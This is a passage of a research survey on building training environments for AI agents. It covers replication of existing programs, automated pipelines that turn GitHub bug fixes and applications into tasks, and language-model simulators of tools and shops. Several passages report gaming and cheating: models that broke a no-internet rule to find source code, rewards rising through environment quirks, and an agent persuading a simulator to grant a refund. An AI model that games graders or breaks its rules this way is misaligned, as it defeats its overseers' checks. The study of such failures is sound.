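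Rebuilding software may do less to teach good judgment. In the April post from Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he thinks judgment doesn't currently carry over well from one field to another. Rebuilding a program involves many choices about how to write it but almost none about what it should do, because the original has settled that. An agent could therefore become much more careful and persistent without getting better at deciding what to build.

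A grader that compares only behavior cannot penalize code that people would struggle to maintain. The code that agents write for ProgramBench suggests that this is a further limit. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals. Most had only one to three files, with fewer and longer functions. A month before the replication proposal, Erdil and colleagues had listed maintainability among the things that are far harder to grade than passing tests. Very large projects might reward maintainability indirectly. Late in the compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones, and better-organized code might have broken less often.

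Mechanize's own tasks, each designed by one engineer, look different from thousands of automatically converted programs. The company may have found that agents learn more from hand-made tasks, or replication may need few engineers.

### Tests, memory and licenses

Barnett and colleagues concede that comprehensive tests are hard to write and take substantial engineering effort. ProgramBench largely addresses this problem for one kind of software. Its automatic check for weak tests reduced the average share of tests that a trivially wrong program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the pipeline then removed those remaining tests. But both benchmarks use programs that take typed commands and give the same output every time. Games and design programs are much harder to compare, because two versions can differ by a few pixels or milliseconds and both be fine. Neither benchmark rewards speed. Carlini's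 compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off.

Exact copying is also rare in ordinary software work, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, though companies do it when they replace an old system or move to a new language. Such projects may become more common as they get cheaper. Sumner says his team would never have ported Bun by hand. After the port, Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer whom Willison quotes, said Bun could now switch to almost any language in a week or two. The analogy with pretraining is a stronger reply to the objection that exact copying is rare. Hardly anyone has a job predicting the next word of a document, but models learned a great deal from doing it. Whether they would learn as much from rebuilding programs is unknown, because the evidence on transfer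 is missing.

A model may have read the source code of these programs during pretraining. This inflates benchmark scores, and in training it would reward the agent for recalling code instead of working out how the program behaves. The ProgramBench instructions, reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), tell agents to rely on observation even if they recognize the program, but it is hard to check whether a model complies.

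Yang and colleagues tested for memorization by making models use a different programming language from the original's. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, which is consistent with some memorization, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorization and found that agents rebuilt some programs without them and failed on others with them. It concludes that memorization may contribute to the results but doesn't explain most of them. Greenblatt also reports successes on large projects that had no solutions on the internet. A developer worried about memorization could use private programs, as Epoch AI does for three of its 25.

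It is easier to stop a model from looking up a program's source code than from recalling it. Yang and colleagues gave models internet access and told them not to cheat. The three stronger models still broke the rules on 20% to 36% of tasks, according to a panel of nine AI judges, mostly by finding the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so cutting off internet access is much more reliable than trying to detect cheating.

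Software licenses could rule out rebuilding some programs. Copyright generally protects a program's code rather than what the program does. Companies have long made legal copies by "clean-room" methods, in which engineers who haven't seen the source code work only from a description of the program's behavior. A model pretrained on the source code doesn't fit this method very well. Open-source licenses usually let anyone run a program and study its output, but many commercial licenses forbid reverse engineering, which would affect much of the professional software that Barnett and colleagues hope to use. According to the *ProgramBench* entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's catalog of benchmarks, each program keeps its original license, so a developer that converts thousands of programs must check thousands of licenses. The developer could also buy the rights to programs, and there is already a market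 for the code of failed startups.

### Could the supply run out?

Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding gotree would take 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, 50 million hours of practice would require about 74,000 to 625,000 programs of that size. Converting even 74,000 programs by hand, at one engineer-week each, would take more than 1,400 years of work, so the proposal depends on automatic conversion. One program can provide several tasks, since an agent might rebuild a single feature or use a different language. Epoch AI gets 132 tasks from 22 programs by asking for each program in six languages. But the analogy with GPT-3 depends on variety, and six versions of one program are much less varied than six different programs.

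Existing software also limits how hard the tasks can get. An agent that exactly matches the original earns the full reward, and its score doesn't show whether it could have done better. Models were still some way from that limit in mid-2026, when none of those tested at launch could rebuild the most complex programs in either benchmark. Developers could later raise the limit by withholding some of the documentation or by rewarding a copy that runs faster than the original. In one of Greenblatt's projects, agents had beaten or come close to beating a piece of commercial software in some respects.

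AI could also write the programs that agents rebuild. These programs don't have to be good, because the grader treats whatever they do as correct. They might still challenge the model that wrote them, since working out a program's rules from its behavior can be harder than writing the program. The drawback is that agents would learn to copy the original's mistakes. The Bun port carried over at least one old bug from Zig, which replication training would have counted as a success.

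Even if all of this works, Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would automate all labor. They think it could produce systems that complete very complex software projects on their own when given a precise design, but those systems wouldn't necessarily be competent at high-level management or at planning outside narrow areas of software. They expect those abilities to require another paradigm, and they think replication training could be a step toward it, much as pretraining was a necessary step toward replication training.

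## Can AI turn code repositories, applications and websites into training environments?

Existing software can supply ordinary work as well as programs to rebuild. A code repository holds years of bugs that somebody reported and fixed, and a shopping site suggests hundreds of errands. Several research groups now have pipelines in which language models find such material, get the software running, and add tasks and graders. The results are executable environments, which run as real code and keep their own state, so an order that an agent cancels stays cancelled. (The alternative is for a language model to make up the application's replies.)

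Most of the pipelines follow roughly the same six steps. People design each step once, and the pipeline repeats it hundreds or thousands of times.

| Step | What models and scripts do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find source material | Search through code changes, task collections or websites | Choose where to look and what qualifies |
| Install and run it | Read the instructions, install the software, fix errors until it works | Supply prompts and starting templates |
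| Write tasks | Reuse a real bug report, or invent a request that fits the data | Decide what kind of work the tasks should involve |
| Write graders | Reuse a project's tests, or write a program that inspects the result | Decide what form the checks may take |
| Run a known solution | Confirm that the grader accepts it and rejects untouched software | Nothing, once the procedure exists |
| Discard what fails | Drop or repair environments that fall short | Set the cutoff and sometimes inspect a sample |

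A script can catch two kinds of broken grader without anyone reading the task. It runs the grader on a known correct solution, which should pass, and on the software before the agent has done anything, which should fail. A grader that gets either one wrong is useless.

### Bug fixes from GitHub

A programmer who fixes a bug in a project on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code, submits the change as a "pull request". A well-documented pull request links to the user's report of the bug, called an issue, and adds a test that would catch the bug if it came back. To turn this into a task, the agent is given the code from before the fix, with the issue as its prompt. The test grades the agent's work, and the programmer's fix is the known solution.

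SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, established this method. In 2025, SWE-smith instead broke Python projects on purpose until their tests failed. This can produce many bugs from one working installation, but Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) warn in *SWE-rebench V2* that invented bugs may lack the noise and ambiguity of real reports. Their pipeline, from the cloud company Nebius, collects real bugs in 20 programming languages.

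The pipeline started with 29.5 million pull requests. Only 8.6 million included tests, and 806,000 of those were also linked to an issue. Dropping repositories with little activity left 584,000 candidates. An agent then had one attempt to install each repository and get its tests running. This produced 41,349 candidates with at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. Three language models then read the issues and rejected any that seemed too vague, which left 32,079 tasks. That is 5.5% of the candidates that reached the installation step, and about one in 920 of the original pull requests.

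Most of the late losses happen at installation, where the agent succeeds on only about 20% of repositories. In a separate test on 103 repositories, the best version of the agent succeeded 27.1% of the time with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. A model that followed a fixed series of steps succeeded 12.1% of the time with one attempt and 15.7% with ten. Badertdinov and colleagues allowed only one attempt per repository to save money, so their low yield reflects the budget as well as the agent's ability.

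The filter for vague issues is weaker. When one model applied the filter's prompt to SWE-bench issues that people had already rated, 83% of the issues it rejected were also unclear to people, but it rejected only about 10% of the issues that people found unclear. The human standard was strict, since an issue counted as unclear if even one of three raters objected. Some of the remaining tasks have a fault that Mechanize's engineers look for, where a test requires a particular name that isn't in the issue. To help with this, the pipeline lists the names that the tests use, so that a trainer can add them to the prompt.

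*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project, OpenSWE, which covers only Python and divides the work among four agents. One reads the repository's documentation for setup instructions. Another writes the recipe for a container that holds the project and everything it depends on. A third writes a script that runs the relevant tests, and can add tests of its own. The pipeline runs this script on the code without the fix, where the tests must fail, and again with the fix, where they must pass. The fourth reads the results. If something went wrong, it tells the responsible agent what to change. If both runs went as required, it checks that the script really ran the tests and didn't just print the code for success.

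The pipeline used the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 64 machines to turn 572,114 pull requests into 45,320 environments in about two weeks. Its yield of 7.9% was close to that of SWE-rebench V2.

Many of the environments that ran were still poor for training. In one, the issue called for a check on the full code that identifies a version of a project, but the test used the first seven characters. Fu and colleagues say this mismatch makes the task unsolvable. In another, the issue gave the file and the exact text to change, which left the agent nothing to work out. To remove such cases, the researchers had another model, GLM-4.7, attempt every task four times, and kept successful attempts only from tasks it solved once or twice. This left about 9,000 environments, or 1.6% of the pull requests.

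Construction cost $891,000 and the attempts cost another $576,000, or about $163 in total for each environment that Fu and colleagues used. A week of a Mechanize engineer's time costs far more, but OpenSWE's tasks were easy enough for GLM-4.7 to solve some of the time.

### Applications that models write or assemble

Repositories mostly provide practice in programming. To practice office work, agents need applications like order systems and mail, but the companies that run the real ones often restrict access. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has models write the applications from scratch. A model reads existing collections of tasks and infers what application each task would need. It then plans the application's data, rules and tools, and writes them as a Python program. The average application has about 19 tools, such as one that lists users and one that sends a message.

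Two more agents test the result. One can't see the code and makes 100 calls to the tools, some of them deliberately wrong, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code and judges whether each response was correct. Song and colleagues set the cutoff at 85% correct, and 191 applications passed. A model then fills each application with data, invents tasks that use the data, and writes small programs that check the application's final state. The reward for the agent being trained is the share of these checks it passes.

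This is cheap, at about $1 per application and 6 cents for each of the roughly 7,000 tasks. But an application can pass even if one in seven calls has a fault, and each task's checks are based on a model's reading of the task rather than on a solution known to work.

*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assembles environments from reusable parts: applications adapted from open-source code, public datasets, actions such as creating an invoice, and business rules such as requiring approval for payments over $10,000. An agent might have to pay a month's invoices when the approval rule appears only in a policy document. The prompt gives the document's location.

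A builder agent combines compatible parts and writes the request, the grader and a known solution. The environment then has to pass several checks:

- The grader rejects the starting state and accepts the state that the known solution produces.
- For every result the grader requires, there is a step in the solution whose removal makes the check fail. A check that passes anyway tests nothing.
- For everything the grader forbids, there is some state that breaks the rule.
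- Resetting the environment restores the starting state exactly.

In the main round of building, 4,662 of 4,794 planned environments (97%) passed every check. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, then attempted each one eight times and solved 71.6% of them at least once. The 1,324 it never solved had seemed like reasonable tasks, so Jiang and colleagues had an agent investigate what went wrong.

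In 52% of the failures, the grader checked for something that wasn't in the request or the business rule. Running the known solution can't reveal this fault, because the same model wrote the grader and the solution, and the solution includes the unstated detail. In another 23%, a record or tool was missing or inconsistent. The remaining 25% were sound tasks that Qwen3.8-27B couldn't solve. One round of repairs raised the solvable share from 71.6% to 88.3%. The 997 repairs addressed 33 causes, so correcting a shared part or instruction often fixed many environments at once. The full collection has 5,465 environments across 223 applications.

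These figures are relevant to Greenblatt's doubt that environments are easy to verify. At least a fifth of the environments that had passed the automatic checks were faulty, and finding the faults took eight attempts at every task and an investigation of each task that went unsolved in all eight. But agents did all of that work, from collecting the parts to diagnosing and repairing the faults. People chose business software as the subject, so the agents were building to a specification. The investigation covered only the unsolved tasks, so if a grader had accepted bad work, its task would have looked solvable and the pipeline would have kept it.

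### Copies of websites and real desktop software

The code behind most commercial websites is private, so a builder who wants a safe version of a site has to recreate it. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, gave a coding agent screenshots of real sites and had it write working copies, each with its own database. The agent opened its copy in a browser, looked for features that didn't work, and fixed them. On average, a site and its tasks, about 50 of them, took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 to create.

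Each copy comes with commands that read the database directly, and the agent in training can't use them. Suppose the task is to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one. A model writes a short program that uses these commands to look up the answer. If the program runs, the task is possible, and the program's output becomes the answer key.

Of 136 sites, 39 failed, most often because the coding agent left out part of the setup, such as the script that starts the server. Chae and colleagues trained agents on the remaining 97. Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 tasks and websites, and judged that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the graders were correct. Most of the grading errors occurred because resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answers no longer matched. Rerunning the program that looks up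 the answers fixes this.

Instead of building a copy of a desktop program, a builder can install the real one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is easy to reset. Gym Anything's *creation_audit* describes a tool for doing this. A person enters the name of a program, such as the drawing application Inkscape, and an agent writes scripts that install it, configure it and set up tasks. The agent then runs the environment to collect evidence that everything works. A separate agent reviews the evidence without seeing the first agent's reasoning and reports problems for the first agent to fix. The process normally includes two of these reviews and takes between 30 minutes and several hours. The documentation gives no success rate, and it suggests that users start the finished environment and watch the desktop themselves.

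### Faster versions of old simulators

Some environments already exist but run too slowly. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) used coding agents to translate game and physics simulators into faster versions. The learners in these simulators are small networks that play games or control simulated bodies, not language models, and simulation can take 50% to 90% of their training time. The most dramatic speedup was for Pokemon Showdown, a battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code that runs on a server for human players. The agents' version runs thousands of battles at once on a graphics chip, raising training speed from 681 steps per second to 15.2 million.

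A fast simulator with a small error in its rules would teach the wrong game. Karten and colleagues therefore compare the two versions at four levels:

1. Tests of single components, such as a physics calculation.
2. Tests of components working together.
3. Full games in both versions, with the same random numbers and the same moves, comparing every step.
4. Training a player in each version and testing it in the other, to see whether any remaining differences affect what it learns.

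The component tests matter most when the simulator is complicated. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, an agent that had only the full-length comparisons still had no working version after 42 iterations. The comparisons showed that the simulation was wrong but not which part was responsible. With the component tests, which caught errors like a force with the wrong sign, the agent needed five iterations.

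Costs ranged from $0.05 for Pong to about $6 for Pokemon Showdown, although the $6 is extrapolated from a subset of the code. People wrote the prompts and designed the tests, and agents wrote all the environment code. One of the five environments, a card game, had no usable simulator to translate, so the agents first built one from rules on the web. An early attempt included rules from a different card game, but the tests caught the mistake.

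Karten and colleagues report that all five translations match their originals. The evidence is weakest for HalfCheetah. Players trained in the fast version scored an average of 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version. The gap of 107 exceeds the margin of 100 that the researchers had set for calling the two versions equivalent.

In NVIDIA's object-counting experiment, an agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, built an environment and trained a model in it with guidance from a researcher. The researcher told the agent to make an environment about counting colored stars, using an existing one about clicking on circles as a reference. The researcher also asked to see examples, chose the model and the training method, and set a five-hour limit. The method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, so the result isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. The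 model's accuracy at counting stars rose sharply, but no separate benchmark tested whether it had improved at anything else.

### What the trained models learned

The language-model studies are a better test because they measure performance on benchmarks outside the training environments. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug fixes with descriptions and tests that people have checked. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests tool use over a conversation. AutomationBench has 600 business workflows in simulated applications, and WebArena-Lite has tasks on five websites.

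| Study | Model | Benchmark | Comparison | After training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 62.4% | Copying a teacher |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | SWE-bench Verified | 63.4% | 66.0% | Copying a teacher |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | BFCL multi-turn | 28.9% | 37.6% | Reinforcement learning |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | BFCL multi-turn | 28.9% | 41.9% | Copying a teacher, then reinforcement learning |
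| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | AutomationBench | 16.0% | 32.0% | Copying a teacher |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | AutomationBench | 37.6% | 40.3% | Reinforcement learning |
| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% | Copying its own successes |
| Chae and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% | Copying its own successes |

Fu and colleagues compared a model trained on OpenSWE with the same model trained in the same way on tasks from the original SWE-rebench, an earlier collection less than half the size. The gain could therefore come from quantity as well as quality. The other rows compare each model with itself before training. Badertdinov and colleagues trained no models on SWE-rebench V2. An earlier 32-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-smith's invented bugs scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but it started from a different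 version of Qwen2.5.

"Copying a teacher" means that another model attempts the tasks, the graders pick out the successful attempts, and the model in training learns to reproduce them. This method produced the biggest gain in the table, doubling Qwen3.6-27B's AutomationBench score. Its teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, already scored 37.6%, and Qwen3.6-27B finished below that. The environments were useful here mainly for producing demonstrations and filtering out the bad ones.

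Qwen3.8-27B learned from its own attempts, without a teacher. It gained 2.7 points, far less than its student's 16, but the student had much more room to improve, so the two figures don't show which method is better. The 2.7 points may also be partly luck. Jiang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between trained versions and the original, and only one was significant at the usual 5% level. The model's reward kept rising long after its benchmark score had leveled off, probably because the model was learning the peculiarities of its training environments.

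This small result bears most directly on whether AI could improve itself by building environments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the environments and graders, scores 32.3% on AutomationBench, less than the model that trained in them. Greenblatt had said it was unclear whether a model could produce something more capable than itself. The experiment weakly suggests that it could, perhaps because checking an invoice payment takes less skill than finding and following the rule. Song and colleagues found a larger gain from reinforcement learning alone, but GPT-4.1, one of the models that built their environments, scores 40.0% on the same benchmark and was well ahead of the model being trained.

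How much the choice of pipeline matters depends on the test. Jiang and colleagues used the same teacher model to produce 2,229 successful attempts in each of five pipelines' environments, then trained Qwen3.6-27B on each set separately. LegoEnv's environments raised its AutomationBench score from 16.0% to 29.5%, while EnvScaler's raised it only to 16.8%. AutomationBench tests business workflows that cross several applications, which LegoEnv specializes in. On MCP-Mark, which tests the use of tools such as GitHub and databases, EnvScaler's environments helped much more, raising the score from 42.5% to 61.4%, though LegoEnv's raised it further, to 72.4%.

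LegoEnv's advantage doesn't depend entirely on real-world material. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the public datasets with model-generated data, the AutomationBench score after training fell from 30.3% to 28.0%. Replacing the actions collected from real workflows lowered it to 27.3%. They trained only one model for each version, so the exact differences are uncertain, but invented material seems to be usable. Using it also wastes more work, because the teacher could solve only about two-thirds of the environments built with it, whereas it had already solved the versions built with real material.

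Adding more environments generally helps, with diminishing returns. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the first 20 applications brought the largest improvement. Fu and colleagues found that each doubling of the amount of training raised scores by roughly the same number of points, with no sign of a plateau.

Training can also teach bad habits that a single benchmark would miss. Every LegoEnv task requires the agent to change something, so no task rewards it for recognizing when not to act. After training to imitate a teacher, both of the weaker Qwen models got five to eight points worse at declining irrelevant tool calls. A person who noticed this could add tasks where the right answer is to do nothing, but the repair process didn't, because each existing task worked as intended.

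### The laboratories' own pipelines

All of these results come from fairly small open models. The large developers may have much better pipelines, but outsiders have little evidence to judge them by. Fu and colleagues call industrial pipelines opaque because their infrastructure is unreleased. They cite two examples, DeepSeek-V3.2's technical report and SWE-Universe, whose title refers to millions of environments. Companies have contributed to some of the open research. For instance, several people who worked on LegoEnv were interns at Tencent, but they tested it on Qwen models, and the results don't show how Tencent trains its own.

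A large developer could at least afford to raise the yields. Badertdinov and colleagues more than doubled their success rate by attempting installation ten times instead of once. At OpenSWE's cost of $163 per usable environment, the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year would pay for about six million. But suitable bug fixes would run out first, since only 806,000 of the 29.5 million pull requests had both a test and a linked issue. Badertdinov and colleagues have started to work around this shortage by releasing more than 120,000 additional tasks from pull requests with no linked issue. A model wrote the missing problem descriptions.

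## Can a language model stand in for the environment?

Simulating an environment with a language model avoids the work of installing, testing and repairing software. The model reads what the agent just did and writes how a tool, customer or website would respond, and the agent continues from that response. ToolEmu, an early system, used simulated tools to look for risky behavior in agents. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, describes simulation as the dominant way to avoid maintaining real services.

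Song and colleagues, who had models write applications as Python programs, rate environments simulated by a language model as easy to produce in large numbers, but not consistent from one call to the next, reproducible over time or transparent in their logic. They give programs full marks on every criterion. These ratings are judgments, and they favor the kind of environment that Song and colleagues build. Other researchers have since measured some of the weaknesses of simulated environments.

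### Cancelling an order in a shop with no database

Suppose an agent in training for customer service calls a tool to cancel order 1182. In an executable shop, a program looks up the order, checks that it hasn't shipped, marks it as cancelled and returns a confirmation. Two functions, both written in code, describe what happens:

next state = T(state, action)

reply = O(state, action)

T, the transition function, updates the shop's data, and O produces what the agent sees. A simulated shop replaces both with a language model, M:

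reply = M(instructions, history, action)

The instructions describe the shop's tools, its rules and the format of its replies. The history is everything the agent and the shop have exchanged so far. Suppose an earlier reply listed order 1182 as "processing" at a price of $40, and the rules allow cancellation before shipping. If the agent cancels the order, the model infers that the cancellation should succeed and writes a confirmation with a $40 refund. The response comes from what the model learned in training about how shops behave, not from code written to produce it, so M works as a learned transition function.

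There is no database, so the only record of the cancellation is the message confirming it. If the agent requests the customer's orders ten steps later, the model has to find that message in the history, show order 1182 as cancelled and leave the other orders as they were.

When the history lacks a fact, the model makes one up. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated airline, in which the agent requested a customer's profile that wasn't in any of the simulator's material. The simulator reused details from the customer's reservation and filled in a plausible email address, street address and date of birth. An invented date of birth does no harm in training as long as the simulator returns the same one if the agent requests it again.

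### Tools, users and web pages

Li, Inan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Simia, which simulates tools. At Meta, Chen, Zhao and colleagues present DreamGym in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025). It simulates web pages and a text-based household. For a web page, the simulator writes a clean list of what the agent could see and click, rather than the page's code.

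Song and colleagues use a language model for a third purpose, to play the customer. The model is given the whole task but doesn't reveal it all at once, so the agent has to ask for the rest. The application behind the conversation is still an ordinary program.

| What the model plays | What it writes | Where the state is | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Li, Inan and colleagues) | The result or error message of each call | In the transcript | The same model reads the transcript and gives 1 for success or 0 for failure |
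| Web pages (Chen and colleagues) | The page that follows each action | In the latest page and the history | The same model predicts it: 1 if the agent has completed the task at the final step, otherwise 0 |
| A user (Song and colleagues) | The customer's next message | The request is in the model's prompt, and the orders are in a program | Code checks the application's final data |

A model simulating a user has much less to keep track of than one simulating a shop. If the simulated customer contradicts herself, the order is still cancelled, and the grader can confirm it. When a model plays the tools and also assigns the reward, there is no record outside the model that could be used to correct the tool outputs or the reward.

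### What happens when agents train this way

Chen and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by several methods. Some versions trained for 80,000 steps in a benchmark's own software. Others trained only in the simulator, or in the simulator first and then for 5,000 steps in the software. They then tested every version in the software. The table shows the three models' average success rates when trained with group relative policy optimization.

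| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Training in the simulator worked almost as well as training in the real environment for shopping and clearly worse for household tasks. It did better on WebArena-Lite, but only because training on the actual sites, which are slow to run and can't be reset reliably, barely worked. The paper's text reports success rates above 30% on WebArena-Lite, but in its results, individual models trained only in the simulator scored between 9.1% and 14.5%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 13.3% with DreamGym, close to the 12.7% that one of the same size reached with Chae and colleagues' recreated websites. The training methods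 differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that models learn much less from simulated pages than from working copies.

DreamGym's results are less surprising given how its simulator was trained and used. The simulator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned from recordings of agents using the real benchmarks, so even the "simulator only" results depended on real data. It also generated extra tasks for the agent to practice on. Without those tasks, the WebShop score fell from 63.9% to 57.3%, so some of the benefit came from the extra practice rather than the simulated replies.

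Simia needs no such recordings for the simulator's own training. OpenAI's o4-mini plays the tools, using a description of them and one sample episode. Li, Inan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to imitate simulated episodes, then gave it reinforcement learning on office tasks that involve a single application. They tested it on tasks that involve two or three:

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
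|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues think the simulator did better because its error messages included the reason for a failure. When the agent couldn't schedule a meeting, the real software returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulator's message gave the reason, that the time overlapped with a lunch break. This explanation is plausible, but the simulator's lead over the real software is probably only two tasks, since most of the two-application scores in the study are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test of 51 tasks.

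Most of Simia's improvement came from imitation. On a customer-service benchmark, training the same Qwen model to imitate episodes written by GPT-5 and o4-mini raised its score from 14.7% to 40.1%, and reinforcement learning in the simulator then added 2.7 points. One model wrote each whole episode in a single pass, including the customer's questions, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. Training on these episodes worked about as well as training on the same amount of data recorded in real software, or better. A larger Qwen model reached 58.9%, still below o4-mini's 63.2%, so the experiment doesn't show that a simulator can produce an agent better than itself.

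In both studies, the "real" environment is the benchmark's own software. WebShop, for example, imitates a shopping site. The experiments therefore compare simulated environments with executable ones, and don't test how either compares with practice on a live service.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, also report strong results from what they call an environment simulator. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 53.6%. But their simulator writes tasks with reference answers, adjusting the difficulty to the agent, and doesn't predict the results of the agent's actions. They also split the household benchmark's longer tasks into single steps. The gain is evidence that generated tasks are useful, but the simulator never had to keep a simulated world consistent.

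### How often is the simulator right?

In 2026, researchers began checking simulated replies against those of the real software. For *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) recorded what happened when an agent used Song and colleagues' applications, then asked seven leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to predict the outcome of 400 separate tool calls. This was easier than what most simulators have to do, because the models could see the tool's source code and all of the application's data from before the call.

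When a call changed nothing, the models almost always correctly predicted no change. When it changed one item, they predicted the new data correctly 36% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. With two changes, the range was 8% to 28%. With five, no model got more than 4% right. Cancelling an order can involve five changes: the order's status, the refund, the stock count, the time of cancellation and an entry in a log. The models did somewhat better on a few calls with more than five changes, because those changes were repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive days in a calendar.

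The scoring is strict. One model predicted all five changes that follow when a user enters a one-time password, but its answer counted as wrong because the timestamp was 34 seconds off. About a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved a value like that timestamp, which no model could know without running the code. Few agents would learn anything harmful from such errors.

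Other errors would badly mislead an agent. When a call submitted three wildlife sightings, three models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although values like 38.75 are valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the same sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, when they were more than eleven days apart. When asked for an analysis of Toyota's stock, it added one for Sony. It also refused to mark a task as completed because the task was supposedly already complete, although the data it had just received listed it as in progress. Letting models reason before they answered helped only a little. DeepSeek's overall accuracy rose from 32.5% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 42.0%.

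The agent would not notice many of these errors. On calls with at least three changes, four of the models wrote exactly the right reply but got the data wrong in at least half of their failures. For example, the agent would read that its order was cancelled, and the mistake would surface only if a later step depended on the refund or the stock count.

Liu and colleagues argue that such errors corrupt training, but they didn't train any agents to test this. Simia and DreamGym suggest that an agent can learn a good deal despite these errors. One likely reason is that agents spend many of their steps looking things up, which doesn't change any data. More than half of the tools in Song and colleagues' applications only look things up.

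### A 99% accurate simulator

Another reason may be that the episodes were short. If a simulator gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, an episode of n steps is free of error with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99%:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

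DreamGym's episodes often last about ten steps. A simulator that is 99% accurate at each step would usually complete an episode of that length without a mistake. But developers now want agents for work that takes hours or days, and in a 100-step episode the same simulator would make at least one mistake nearly two-thirds of the time.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and independent. A wrong timestamp may never matter, but if the model falsely says that an order has already shipped, that statement becomes part of the history it uses to write later replies, so one mistake can lead to more. Programs have bugs too, but a bug usually produces the same result each time, so a builder can find and fix it.

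### Agreeable customers and gullible shops

A simulated customer is probably easier to deal with than a real one. It has a complete written brief and is played by a model trained to be helpful. Unless the prompt says otherwise, it is likely to answer every question, know its order number and stay until the end. Real customers misremember what they bought, change their minds or leave. An agent that trains only with cooperative customers gets little practice at handling difficult ones.

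The usual tests could easily miss this weakness. In the customer-service benchmark that Li, Inan and colleagues use, GPT-4.1 plays the customer. Builders can write prompts for rude or forgetful customers, but they would need records of actual conversations to know how often each kind should appear.

Reinforcement learning can also train an agent to exploit a simulator's mistakes. If a language model is simulating a shop and the agent writes "the manager has approved this refund," the claim becomes part of the history, and the model may treat it as fact in its next reply. If the same model also grades the attempt, it may accept the claim again and reward the agent for it. In a shop run by ordinary code, writing that sentence would not change the database.

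*EnvFactory* (2026), which favors executable environments, raises the related objection that invented replies make it hard for reinforcement learning to carry over to real applications. Simia's agents did improve in real software, so they can't have learned only tricks that work on o4-mini. But their reinforcement learning lasted only 64 training steps, and a longer run would give an agent more time to discover such tricks. Guo and colleagues report no signs of reward hacking, but their agents had to match reference answers and had no simulated shop to persuade.

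### Keeping the facts outside the model

The most direct remedy is to let code keep the records and use a language model only for what is hard to program, as Song and colleagues do with their simulated customers. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a mixed design for simulating tools. Fixed rules first check that the tool exists and that the agent has supplied the right inputs. A cache then returns any stored reply, so the same question gets the same answer. Otherwise, a model trained on 241,949 requests to real tools and their responses writes the reply. Stored replies work well for stable facts, such as the distance between two cities, but are riskier for an order's status, which should change after a cancellation.

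Real records can also help builders write better code. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests programmed imitations of personal applications by recreating the exact situation in which a real tool gave a reply and running the imitation from there. On two measures of textual similarity to the real tools' replies, the imitations scored about three times as high as a baseline system, which tended to return generic error messages where the real tools gave specific ones. Such checks are still uncommon, and the survey by Li and colleagues lists fidelity, or how closely an environment matches what it imitates, among the qualities researchers have studied too little.

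Training on recorded outcomes makes a simulator more accurate, but the gains are limited. Liu and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on 6,230 recorded tool calls. It predicted the data correctly 45.3% of the time, slightly more often than any of the seven leading models. It was right on only 2% of calls with five changes.

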